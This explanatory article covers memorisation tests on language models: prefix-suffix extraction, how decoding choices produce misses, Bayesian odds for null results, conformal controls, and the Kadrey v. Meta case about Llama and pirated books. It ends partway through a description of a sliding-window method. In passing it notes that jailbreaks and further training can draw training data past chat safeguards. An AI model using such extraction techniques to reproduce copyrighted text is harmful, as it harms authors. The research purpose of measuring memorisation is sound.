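# What a failed memorisation test says about a model's training data

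## What memorisation tests measure and what a null result is

A memorisation test is an attempt to make a language model reproduce a particular text, usually to find out whether that text was in the model's training data. Outsiders can seldom inspect the data, so the model's output is often their only evidence. A long word-for-word reproduction is fairly easy to interpret, but it is much less clear what to conclude when the model doesn't reproduce the text.

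In a simple memorisation test, someone types half a page of a novel into a model and lets it continue. The model may write plausible prose with the right characters, but it doesn't reproduce the next half page, so the person concludes that the novel was not in the training data. The conclusion may be true, but whether the test supports it depends on how the test works and how often it misses books that were in the data.

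### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "once upon a", a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably rank "time" first (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. In training, a developer runs the model over a huge corpus and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. This produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most developers then add post-training, further training that makes the model answer like a chatbot, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

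A separate rule turns the probabilities into text by picking one token, adding it to the prompt, and running the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt has a single continuation. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the continuation varies from one attempt to the next. A low temperature makes sampling favour the most probable tokens more strongly, and top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most probable tokens (research on memorisation often sets k at 40).

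### Trained on, memorised, extractable

Arguments about failed tests tend to run three statements together:

- The text was in the training data.
- The model memorised the text.
- A particular procedure can extract the text from the model.

A text in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. Because slightly different copies of the same text circulate, a definition of membership has to state how similar a copy must be to count. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) choose a measure of distance between two token sequences, such as the number of edits that turn one into the other, and set a tolerance. A text is a member if the training data contain any sequence within that tolerance of it. Only an exact copy counts at a tolerance of zero, while a small positive tolerance also includes near-exact copies. Including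 them is sensible, since training on a passage with one comma moved has much the same effect on a model. But a positive tolerance also makes non-membership harder to establish, because a developer who removed the exact file may have left a near-copy somewhere else.

A model has memorised a training text when it gives the text a higher probability than the text's general predictability can explain. Any competent model gives stock phrases a high probability, whatever its training data, so a high probability alone doesn't show memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann use a broader definition, written for lawyers, under which a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means. The narrower definition has the advantage of being measurable.

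Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised text, exactly or nearly so. Reproducing a text does not count as extraction if the model has not memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chat-trained model to repeat passages pasted into the prompt, and it repeated 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of those from after its training. The model was copying the prompt, so the test gave no information about what it had memorised.

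On these definitions, extraction implies memorisation, and memorisation implies membership, since a model cannot memorise what its training data lacked. But a successful extraction shows only that the passage was in the training data, and the passage may have come from a source other than the book under test. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with a copyrighted book that quotes the King James Bible and extracted the quoted passage. The model's developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books.

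A text can be in a model's training data without being memorised. Models do not memorise everything they are trained on, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues add that models cannot, given the size of the corpora. A text can also be memorised but impossible to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a 50-token passage with a probability of about 10<sup>-21</sup> can still count as memorised, because comparable prose from outside the training data has an even lower probability. Producing such a passage at least once, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

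### The prefix-suffix test

Most published extraction rates come from one simple test, which the technical literature calls discoverable extraction. It goes as follows:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from the text.
2. Split them into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the last 50).
3. Give the model the prefix as its prompt, and nothing else.
4. Let the model generate 50 tokens, usually by greedy decoding.
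5. Compare the output with the real suffix. If the two are identical, the test has a hit.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, about 37 words of English, as the field's minimum suffix length, since a shorter match may be coincidence. A longer suffix lowers the hit rate. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages that they knew to be in the corpus. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of them, though it also completed some passages that it could not have memorised. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the 5,000.

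That is 37 passages out of 5,000, so treating each miss as proof of absence would have been wrong 4,963 times. A more sensitive version of the test, which used probabilities instead of a single greedy output, raised the share to only about 3%. The rate therefore seems to be low mainly because little of Wikipedia can be extracted, at least with prompts of this kind, and less because greedy decoding is insensitive.

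### The probability of a whole suffix

The more sensitive version rests on a short formula. Call the prefix *x* and the tokens of the suffix *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>50</sub>. The probability that the model produces the whole suffix in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

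A researcher who can run the model can calculate *p* without generating any text. They feed the model the prefix and the true suffix together, read off the probability of each token in the suffix, and multiply these probabilities. This takes a single pass, even for passages that would take a million attempts to generate.

The probability of generating a suffix is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the suffix gets longer. Suppose that a model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 90%. Then *p* = 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. This is very high compared with ordinary prose. At 50% a token, *p* would be less than one in a thousand trillion. The model has plainly learned the passage very well, but a single sampled continuation will miss it 99.5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,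 so an even chance of seeing the passage takes 135 attempts and a 95% chance takes 580. Doubling the suffix to 100 tokens cuts the chance per attempt to about 0.003%.

The arithmetic applies to sampling. Greedy decoding would reproduce this same passage on the first attempt, because a token with a probability of 90% is always the most probable one. So the same model, given the same prompt, yields a hit or a near-certain miss depending on a setting that casual chatbot users may not know about. But greedy decoding misses a passage if the true token is the model's second choice at even one point.

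### Five choices that can each produce a miss

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues break every memorisation test into five parts, which together make up an extraction procedure: the model, the method of generating text, the prompts, the score, and the rule for deciding when a text counts as reproduced. A null result means that the procedure did not reproduce the text being tested. Each of the five choices can produce a null result even when the text was in the training data.

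The result of a memorisation test depends partly on the model tested. Post-training changes what a model outputs without necessarily removing what its weights hold. Cooper notes that chat-trained models tend not to emit training data under the standard test, while jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training to refuse) and further training can bring the data out. A person who tests the chatbot may therefore get nothing even when the underlying completion model would have reproduced the page. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that commercial products may also have filters that check outputs against a list of copyrighted works, so the model may produce the text without the user seeing it. Larger models can also reproduce more of their training data. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, ran the greedy test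 on Pythia, a family of open models that share a public training corpus called the Pile. On the same 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails, the version with 1 billion weights reproduced 0.76% and the version with 12 billion reproduced 3.07%.

A test can miss memorised text because of how it generates output. Hayes and colleagues also report a clear example of this. They gave the largest Pythia model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, and greedy decoding produced the next 36 tokens correctly. The correct 37th token was only the model's second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the output diverged from the passage. If it had picked the correct token there, it would have reproduced the rest of the suffix. Top-k sampling produced the complete suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights,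 greedy decoding found 1.3% of the Enron suffixes, whereas top-k sampling could find 9.04% given enough attempts.

Small differences in a prompt can determine how much memorised text a model produces. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with "3.14159" and got the first 25 digits of pi. With "pi is 3.14159" they got 799. A tester who tried only the first prompt would have underestimated how much the model had memorised. For *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and another group of colleagues took sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens from the Pile and prompted models for the last 50. The more of the preceding text they supplied, the more memorised suffixes they found. Some of the gain was probably because longer context makes any text easier to predict, since GPT-2,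 which was not trained on the Pile, also did nearly twice as well with 950 tokens of context as with 50. Even so, a null result from a half-page prompt doesn't show that a ten-page prompt would also fail.

An exact-match score gives zero to any output that differs from the true suffix. In the Pythia example, the greedy output failed even though its character-level edit distance from the true suffix was only 13.6%, and a reader would have recognised the passage at once. A score that tolerates a few edits would catch some of these cases, and a score based on probability would catch others, because it gives credit to a suffix that the model ranks very highly but does not output.

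Even a good score needs a threshold above which it counts as a hit, and testers usually set it high to avoid false alarms. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a suffix as extracted only if its probability is at least 0.1%, and treat everything lower as zero. They say their figures almost certainly under-count memorisation. In a 2025 novel published after the models they tested were trained, nothing except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached 10<sup>-13</sup>%. A training passage with a probability of 0.01% would be far above that level but still count as a miss.

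Because of the five choices, a null result reflects the procedure as much as the text. In the scheme of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, the final rule can output only a claim that the model memorised the text or no claim. It cannot output "not memorised" or "not in the training data". If a procedure hits members more often than non-members, each miss must make membership at least slightly less likely, by an amount that depends on the procedure's error rates. Their statement that failure to extract a text is not evidence that it is a non-member is therefore too strong if taken literally, though it is right as a warning against inferring absence from a single miss.

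### Who relies on the tests

Model developers publish extraction rates in the technical reports for new models. Hayes and colleagues cite the reports for Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3, both of which used the greedy test. They argue that such rates understate how much a user can extract by trying the same prompt many times, and can overstate how much a user can extract in only a few tries.

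Researchers compare models using standard sets of questions called benchmarks. The people who make them worry instead about contamination, which means that the questions or answers were in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect recall instead of ability. If a benchmark maker prompts a model with half a question and the model doesn't produce the second half, the result is null. Benchmark makers welcome this result, so it is especially tempting for them to conclude that the question was not in the training data.

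Authors and publishers want tests to find memorisation. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint included passages that GPT-4 had produced when given the openings of *Times* articles. Some were hundreds of words long, with only scattered changes from the original. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had either instructed the model to recite or picked its examples from many attempts, so the dispute is in effect about the extraction procedure. Defendants in such cases also point to low average extraction rates and call memorisation a rare bug. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues object that a low average can hide a few works that a model has memorised almost entirely.

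Judges have to weigh these results, often through expert witnesses, and the research now reaches them quickly. Cooper wrote the 2026 note after prospective plaintiffs got in touch about citing a paper whose headline figures, in Cooper's view, rest on matches as short as five words. If Cooper is right, those figures overstate memorisation. Reading absence into a null result is the opposite error, but it similarly mistakes the output of one procedure for a direct view of what the model contains.

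## How far a null result should change the odds

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues write that failure to extract a text is not evidence that it was missing from the training data. Probability theory implies that it is. If extracting a text would make it more probable that the text was in the training data, then trying and failing to extract it must make that less probable, though perhaps only very slightly. Much of the conflict comes from two different uses of the word "evidence". A practical problem remains, because how much a null result counts depends on a number that testers often don't have.

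### The argument that absence counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the second answer in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* with an example from the Second World War. In February 1942, the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested they were waiting for a coordinated attack. Yudkowsky replies that a secret network might well hold back for a while, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. The lack of sabotage should therefore have made Warren less suspicious, if only a little.

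Someone who is sure that a developer trained a model on a certain novel may wrongly treat the model's failure to recite it as a sign of a cover-up. A cover-up is possible, since developers do sometimes filter outputs. But if filtering hides a memorised novel perfectly, the model behaves like one that never saw it, and the null result is not evidence for or against membership.

The philosopher Elliott Sober reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion from the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out Sober's argument with an expedition looking for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. The expedition is more likely to find one if the species share an ancestor than if they don't. It is therefore more likely to find nothing if they don't, so finding nothing counts against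 a common ancestor. Sober concludes that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false taken literally. He reads it charitably as meaning that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, counts absent evidence against a hypothesis only if someone has searched for it and it is more probable if the hypothesis is true, given everything the searcher knows. Normally, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, there will be no tracks either way, and the owner can learn nothing from their absence. Likewise, if a chatbot has a filter that blocks every long quotation, a tester who knows about the filter should not change their mind at all when no long quotation appears.

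### The odds rule

Bayes's theorem gives the size of the change. The odds of membership are the probability that a text is a member divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4. Write *M* for "the text is a member" and "miss" for a null result. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(M \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{miss} \mid M)\,\Pr(M)}{\Pr(\text{miss})}$$

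The formula for a non-member has the same denominator, so dividing one formula by the other cancels it:

$$\frac{\Pr(M \mid \text{miss})}{\Pr(\text{not } M \mid \text{miss})} = \frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{miss} \mid M)}{\Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The left side is the new odds, and the first fraction on the right is the old odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the miss. Its top is the share of members that the test fails to detect, or 1 − sensitivity. Its bottom is the share of non-members that the test correctly leaves alone, or 1 − false-positive rate. So:

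$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose a test detects 90% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. A null result multiplies the odds of membership by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so a 50% probability falls to 9.5%. If the test instead detects 5% of members and never flags a non-member, a null result multiplies the odds by 0.95, and the probability falls only to 48.7%. When the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are equal, a null result leaves the odds unchanged. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found such a case when they asked a model to repeat passages from the prompt, and it repeated members and non-members equally often.

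A null result would be no evidence at all only if the procedure gave a positive result for members exactly as often as for non-members. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues point out that models don't memorise everything and that procedures don't extract everything memorised, but this shows only that sensitivity is below 100%, perhaps far below, and so that a miss is weak evidence. Lemley and Cooper (2026) are more careful in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, where they write that a failed extraction doesn't necessarily imply that the model has not memorised the text, which neither Yudkowsky nor Sober would dispute.

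A hit changes the odds by a different ratio, sensitivity divided by false-positive rate, which can be enormous even for a test that seldom hits. The same test can therefore have nearly conclusive hits and nearly worthless misses. Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 50% and uses a test with a sensitivity of 0.74% and no false positives. A hit has a 0.37% chance of occurring and would raise the probability to 100%, while a miss has a 99.63% chance and would lower it to 49.8%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 50%. Yudkowsky points out that this average must equal the starting probability in every case, so a rare, large rise is balanced by a common, tiny fall.

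### Strevens's objection

Strevens accepts the arithmetic but questions its use. To apply the law of likelihood to an unsuccessful dig, a scientist needs the probability of finding no fossil if the intermediate form did exist. That probability depends on where the animals lived, how they died, how often their remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that the unsuccessful dig is evidence against the form's existence, but not on whether that evidence is strong or very weak. Strevens argues that without a figure for its strength, they can't tell whether the form probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

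By contrast, discovering a fossil is overwhelming evidence that the form existed, whatever the chance of finding one was, because the probability of finding a fossil of a form that never existed is zero. Strevens therefore suggests reading the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence, which is evidence whose strength does not depend on anyone's personal probabilities.

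If a model produces a long, distinctive passage word for word, we can conclude that the passage was very probably in its training data without knowing the test's sensitivity. If the model doesn't produce it, how far the odds should change depends on that sensitivity. One person may think that a model would surely have memorised a well-known novel, and another that models memorise very few of the books in their training data. Both can apply the odds rule correctly to the same null result and reach very different conclusions.

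Strevens is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and concedes that its consequences are rather extreme. On his reading, no amount of fruitless searching counts as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless the search has covered every place where it could be. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, addresses a related difficulty in the study of the distant past, where researchers use absent evidence even though they didn't much expect to find any. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. A null result from a chatbot can be useful in the same way, because it gives the tester a reason to check whether a filter or the chat training is responsible.

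The objection is weaker for language models than for fossils in one respect, because some developers publish their training data. For those models, a researcher can take texts that are certainly in the training data and count how many the test detects. The same check is impractical for fossils, since it would mean burying animals and waiting for them to fossilise.

### How a matched comparison controls false positives

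Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues designed their method to make sure that a claim of memorisation is sound, not to interpret a failed test. To separate memorisation from predictability, they run the same procedure on matched controls, which are texts known to be absent from the training data but with the same source, format and length as the texts under test. The model can't have memorised the controls, so their scores show what predictability alone can produce.

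They turn this comparison into a formal rule called a conformal test. It works as follows:

1. Fix the whole extraction procedure and choose a target false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, before looking at any scores.
2. Draw a number *N* of controls, selecting them in the same way as the texts under test.
3. Score every control, for example by the probability that the model gives its suffix.
4. Score the text under test, called the candidate, in exactly the same way.
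5. Count the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, add 1, and divide by *N* + 1. The result is the candidate's *p*-value.
6. Claim that the model memorised the candidate if the *p*-value is at or below the target. Otherwise make no claim.

The rule works because a non-member's score is one more draw from the same source as the *N* control scores. When all *N* + 1 scores are ranked, a non-member is equally likely to land in any position, so its chance of landing in the top *K* is *K*/(*N* + 1). With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, *K* is 5, so the candidate must beat the fifth-highest control. A non-member will do so with a probability of at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, which is the certified false-positive rate. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, and ties count against the candidate, which can only make false claims rarer. But the number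 of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the certified rate can't be lower than 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of controls, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is somewhat too low. In the example, the true false-positive rate stays below 0.18% for 95% of possible sets. The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 non-members at the 0.1% level should expect about five false claims. Finally, the controls must be well matched to the candidates. If the controls are less predictable, non-members will pass more often than the certified rate.

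The conformal test's guarantee on false positives does not depend on the scores of members of the training data. Two models could give identical scores to the controls even if one had memorised nine-tenths of its training data and the other none. The test would set the same threshold and certify the same false-positive rate for both, but a miss would be strong evidence of absence for the first model and no evidence for the second. A test that never returned a positive would also satisfy the guarantee. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues state explicitly that their test bounds false positives but not misses.

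Most of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "evidence". If it means a claim with a certified error rate, a miss is not evidence, because the test has no certified error rate for misses. If it means anything that should change the odds, a miss is evidence whenever the test hits members more often than non-members. Stephens suspects that some of the slogan's appeal comes from the first meaning, which is common in medicine, where a drug trial can show no significant difference from a placebo because it had too few patients. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, makes the same complaint about biology, where conventional *p*-values can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Halsey recommends the likelihood ratio, which is the quantity in the odds rule, as one remedy.

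Memorisation researchers concentrate on false positives because their methods descend from computer security, where researchers consider it worse to claim falsely that a text was in the training data than to miss one that was. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the same preference in work on extraction. The preference makes sense for proving memorisation, but showing that a text was absent requires a low rate of misses instead.

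### The Wikipedia experiment

The best data for putting numbers into the odds rule come from the Wikipedia experiment on OLMo 2 32B. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues drew 5,000 members at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023. Their 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. They ran the greedy prefix-suffix test on both sets with both 10-token and 50-token suffixes.

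With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the members and 91 of the controls, for a certified false-positive rate of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. The test would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction even on text the model had never seen. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the members and one control, for a certified rate of 2/5,001, or 0.04%.

When the researchers examined that one control, they found that a 2024 entry had reused text from before the cutoff, so the passage was in effect a member and not a real false positive. A fuller search found 12 such passages among the 5,000 controls. The more sensitive version of the test scores suffixes by probability. At its strictest setting, where a candidate must beat every control, including the 12 passages lowered the memorisation rate, after subtracting false positives, from 3.06% to 0.44%. Contaminated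 controls never lead to false claims of memorisation, but they can hide most of the memorisation a test would otherwise find, so a tester who wants to learn something from misses has to check the controls too.

The published rates can go directly into the odds rule. In the table's rows for the probability scores, the share of members flagged is the memorisation rate the researchers report plus the certified false-positive rate, which they had subtracted. These rows use all the controls, including the 12 contaminated ones.

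| Test on OLMo 2 32B | Members flagged | False-positive rate | Effect of a miss on the odds | Effect of a hit on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 10-token suffix | 7.54% | 1.84% | × 0.942 | × 4.1 |
| Greedy, 50-token suffix | 0.74% | 0.04% | × 0.993 | × 18.5 |
| Probability score, 50 tokens, strict threshold | 2.74% | 0.1% | × 0.974 | × 27 |
| Probability score, 50 tokens, looser threshold | about 10% | 1% | × 0.91 | × 10 |
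| Probability score, 50 tokens, loosest threshold | about 28% | 10% | × 0.80 | × 2.8 |

The greedy 50-token test is the usual way to demonstrate memorisation, but of the tests in the table, its misses are the weakest evidence that a text was not in the training data. Loosening the threshold makes a miss more informative, though it also makes a hit less convincing. Even at the loosest threshold, a miss lowers the probability that the text was in the training data only from 50% to about 44%.

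Loose thresholds also make the result more sensitive to poor matching. With suffixes of a single token, the model was right for 65% of members and 58% of controls. Some of that gap could come from memorisation, and some from the 2024 entries covering newer events, which are harder to predict. A mismatch of a few percentage points hardly matters when the test flags almost no controls, but it could account for much of the result when the test flags more than half of them.

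### Three calculations

The figure of 0.74% is enough to show how null results add up and when they stop doing so. The calculations below assume a false-positive rate of zero, because the only control that the model completed was contaminated. The true rate could be higher. *Missing data as data* describes a rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in *n* trials, its rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which here is about 0.06%. Using 0.06% instead of zero would make no practical difference.

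A tester thinks a passage is equally likely to be in the training data or not, tries it once and gets a miss. The miss multiplies the odds that it is in the data by (1 − 0.0074)/(1 − 0), or about 0.993, which lowers the probability from 50% to 49.8%. Trying the same passage again would change nothing, since greedy decoding always gives the same output. In practice, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues are right about this case.

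**Five thousand independent passages.** Suppose the developer trained on either all of a dataset or none of it, and a tester tries 5,000 passages from it without a hit. If the dataset was in the training data, and each passage independently had a 0.74% chance of being one that the model completes, the tester would expect about 37 hits. The chance of seeing none is 0.9926<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>-16</sup>. Although one miss is almost worthless as evidence, 5,000 seem to rule out membership completely. About 93 misses would halve the odds of membership, and 310 would cut them to a tenth.

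**A dataset that might leave no trace.** The second calculation is only as good as its assumption of independence, which is doubtful. Passages from one dataset go through the same training run, and whatever keeps a model from reproducing one of them may keep it from reproducing all of them. The developer may have shown the model each passage only once, for example, or later chat training may have suppressed recitation in general. Assume, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a dataset in the training data left no extractable passage at all, and that otherwise the 0.74% rate applies. The chance of *n* misses in a row from a dataset that was in the training data is then

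$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9926^{\,n}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first term stays at 0.1. The odds can therefore never fall more than tenfold, however many passages the tester tries. Starting from 50%, the probability of membership falls as follows:

| Passages tried, all misses | Passages independent | 10% chance of no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 32.2% | 34.6% |
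| 500 | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | effectively 0 | 9.1% |

Under the third calculation's assumption, the first 500 misses account for nearly all of the drop in probability, and the next 4,500 lower it by less than two percentage points. After the first 500, the tester knows that the procedure can't extract this dataset from this model. The remaining doubt is whether a dataset can be in the training data and still give that result, and testing more passages from the same dataset can't settle that. This is a real possibility, since the same researchers found almost no sign that Llama 3.1 had memorised one of the books in its training data.

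### Positive controls

A technician testing samples for a virus will usually include a positive control, a sample known to contain the virus. If the test misses it, the negative results for the other samples mean little. The equivalent for a memorisation test is to run it on texts that are known to be in the training data and are as similar as possible to the text in question. The share it detects is an estimate of its sensitivity, the missing number in the odds rule. The less a tester knows about that sensitivity, the less they can conclude from a null result. Measuring it is also the best answer to Strevens, because it replaces personal guesses with a rate that others can check.

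To lower a probability of 50% to 5% with one null result, a test with no false positives has to detect about 95% of members, far more than any procedure in the Wikipedia experiment detected.

Tests for benchmark contamination often lack a positive control. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) audited a common test that gives a model the first part of a maths problem and checks whether it produces the rest. Anand ran it on seven open models, using recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as non-members (problems not in the training data). When the prompt contained 80% of a problem, the models completed the remainder exactly in 8.6% of cases, mostly because AIME problems tend to end in a short, predictable request. When it contained 60% or less, they never did. False positives weaken null results as well as hits. If a test flags 8.6% of non-members and only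 8.6% of members, a miss doesn't change the odds that a problem was in the training data.

Anand could not measure sensitivity, because none of the seven models had a fully searchable training corpus. As the closest substitute, Anand searched for the problems in two related public corpora. A version of the test that accepts near matches flagged Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, on 1 of 28 problems that appeared in one of them, a collection of web text, and on 16 of 163 that appeared in neither. If those were the test's true rates, a miss would slightly *raise* the odds that the model had seen a problem. The numbers are small and neither corpus is Olmo 3's own, so the reversal is weak evidence. But it shows that testers can't assume their test flags problems in the training data more often than other problems. Anand suggests repeating the measurement on a model such as OLMo 2, whose corpus is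 searchable.

A positive control has to use the same model as the real test, or at least one that has gone through the same stages of training. Anand cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, completed 54.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark exactly. A model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on a stronger model's outputs completed 2.6% exactly under the same kind of prompt. Anand treats the drop as consistent with hidden contamination, but not as proof of it. Because a model trained from a heavily flagged one can show almost no recall, Anand advises treating a negative result as weak evidence. Anyone who applied the sensitivity measured on the first model to the second could badly overrate a null result.

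The controls also have to match the claim. For a claim about one passage, a few thousand known passages will give a good estimate of sensitivity. For a claim about a dataset, the tester needs to know how often a dataset that was in the training data produces no hits at all. Each known dataset then counts as one observation, and so do the 5,000 Wikipedia passages together, because they come from a single source. To show with 95% confidence that a dataset is missed less than 10% of the time, a tester would need about 30 datasets known to be in the training data, all of which produced at least one hit.

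When a commercial model's training data is secret, a tester may not know of any text that was certainly in it. The tester can instead use texts that almost any large corpus will contain, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories. But the corpus probably contains these many times over, and Lemley and Cooper note that duplication makes memorisation more likely. If the model recites Sherlock Holmes, the tester learns that the procedure can work on that model, but learns little about how often it would detect an obscure novel or a benchmark question that appeared in the training data once.

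## Books that Llama was trained on and barely reproduces

Most companies keep their training data secret, but a lawsuit can reveal some of it. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Richard Kadrey, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the main claim in June 2025. By then nobody disputed that Meta had trained on the books. The company had downloaded at least 666 copies of them, and every one of the books was in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks.

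It is certain that Llama was trained on the plaintiffs' books, which outsiders can seldom say of a commercial model and a given book. Yet neither side's expert witness could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of them.

### What the experts tried

Both experts used prompts designed to make a model reproduce its training data, which Meta calls adversarial prompting. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria treats a token as a word or punctuation mark, but 50 tokens are usually fewer than 50 words.

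The plaintiffs' expert, Cristina Lopes, did a little better, getting 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the result differently, as a single passage of roughly 50 tokens from each book, on average. Lopes agreed under questioning that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria's ruling doesn't give the length of the prompts, the number of attempts or the method of generating text, so readers can't work out from it how sensitive either expert's procedure was.

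Lopes's outputs are not a null result by the standards of memorisation research. The field's usual minimum for a suffix is fifty tokens, and an exact match of that length from a distinctive part of a novel would be good evidence that the model had trained on the passage. The null result concerns the rest of each book. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case reports the court as noting that Llama "did not regurgitate any works", which a reader could easily take to mean that Llama reproduced none of their text.

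Chhabria attributed Llama's limited reproduction of books partly to post-training, which Meta had used to stop its models from outputting copyrighted text. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) also blamed post-training for Llama's failure to recite whole novels, and quoted an internal Meta document that called Llama "annoyingly good at quoting books". One of the plaintiffs, Matthew Klam, had asked Llama for text from his own book and got a refusal that cited copyright. Meta's lawyers told the court that the model had needed post-training to answer that way. A memorisation test would have recorded this refusal as a null result, even though Meta had certainly trained on the book.

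### What the court used the result for

American copyright law allows some unauthorised copying as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors, and the most important is usually the effect on the market for the original work. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books and so compete with them. Chhabria rejected this argument because the pieces were so small. He cited an earlier case about Google Books, a search tool that let users see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book. An appeals court had found that even this did no significant harm to sales.

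Chhabria also used the result as partial support for two lesser points, that Meta had not simply repackaged the books and that copying them whole mattered less than it otherwise might. Meta won on the claim about training, though mainly because the plaintiffs had presented no real evidence for what Chhabria considered their best argument, that AI-written books would flood the market.

The experts' result was suitable evidence on whether Llama's output could substitute for the books, because readers can't replace a book with text that the model never outputs. For that question, it didn't matter whether Llama had failed to memorise the books or Meta had trained it not to recite them. But the result couldn't show that the books were missing from the training data. Meta had trained on every book in the suit, so anyone who concluded otherwise from the experts' outputs alone would have been wrong.

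The result also doesn't apply to books in general. Meta's lawyers cited testimony by Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, that language models generally can't regurgitate a whole novel, a chapter or probably even a paragraph. He made an exception for famous quotations that appear thousands of times in the training data. He may well be right about most books, but researchers have since extracted a close copy of an entire novel from one of Meta's models.

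### Measuring a whole book

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books from Books3. According to 404 Media, the books were a random sample of popular, lesser-known and public-domain works, plus some by plaintiffs in the Kadrey case.

Their method slides a window through the whole book:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book, split them as in the prefix-suffix test, and calculate *p*, the probability of the suffix.
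2. Move the window forward slightly, so that it overlaps heavily with the last one, and repeat to the end of the book.
3. Choose a minimum probability, such as 1%, and mark every character that lies inside at least one suffix that reaches it.
4. Divide the number of marked characters by the length of the book.

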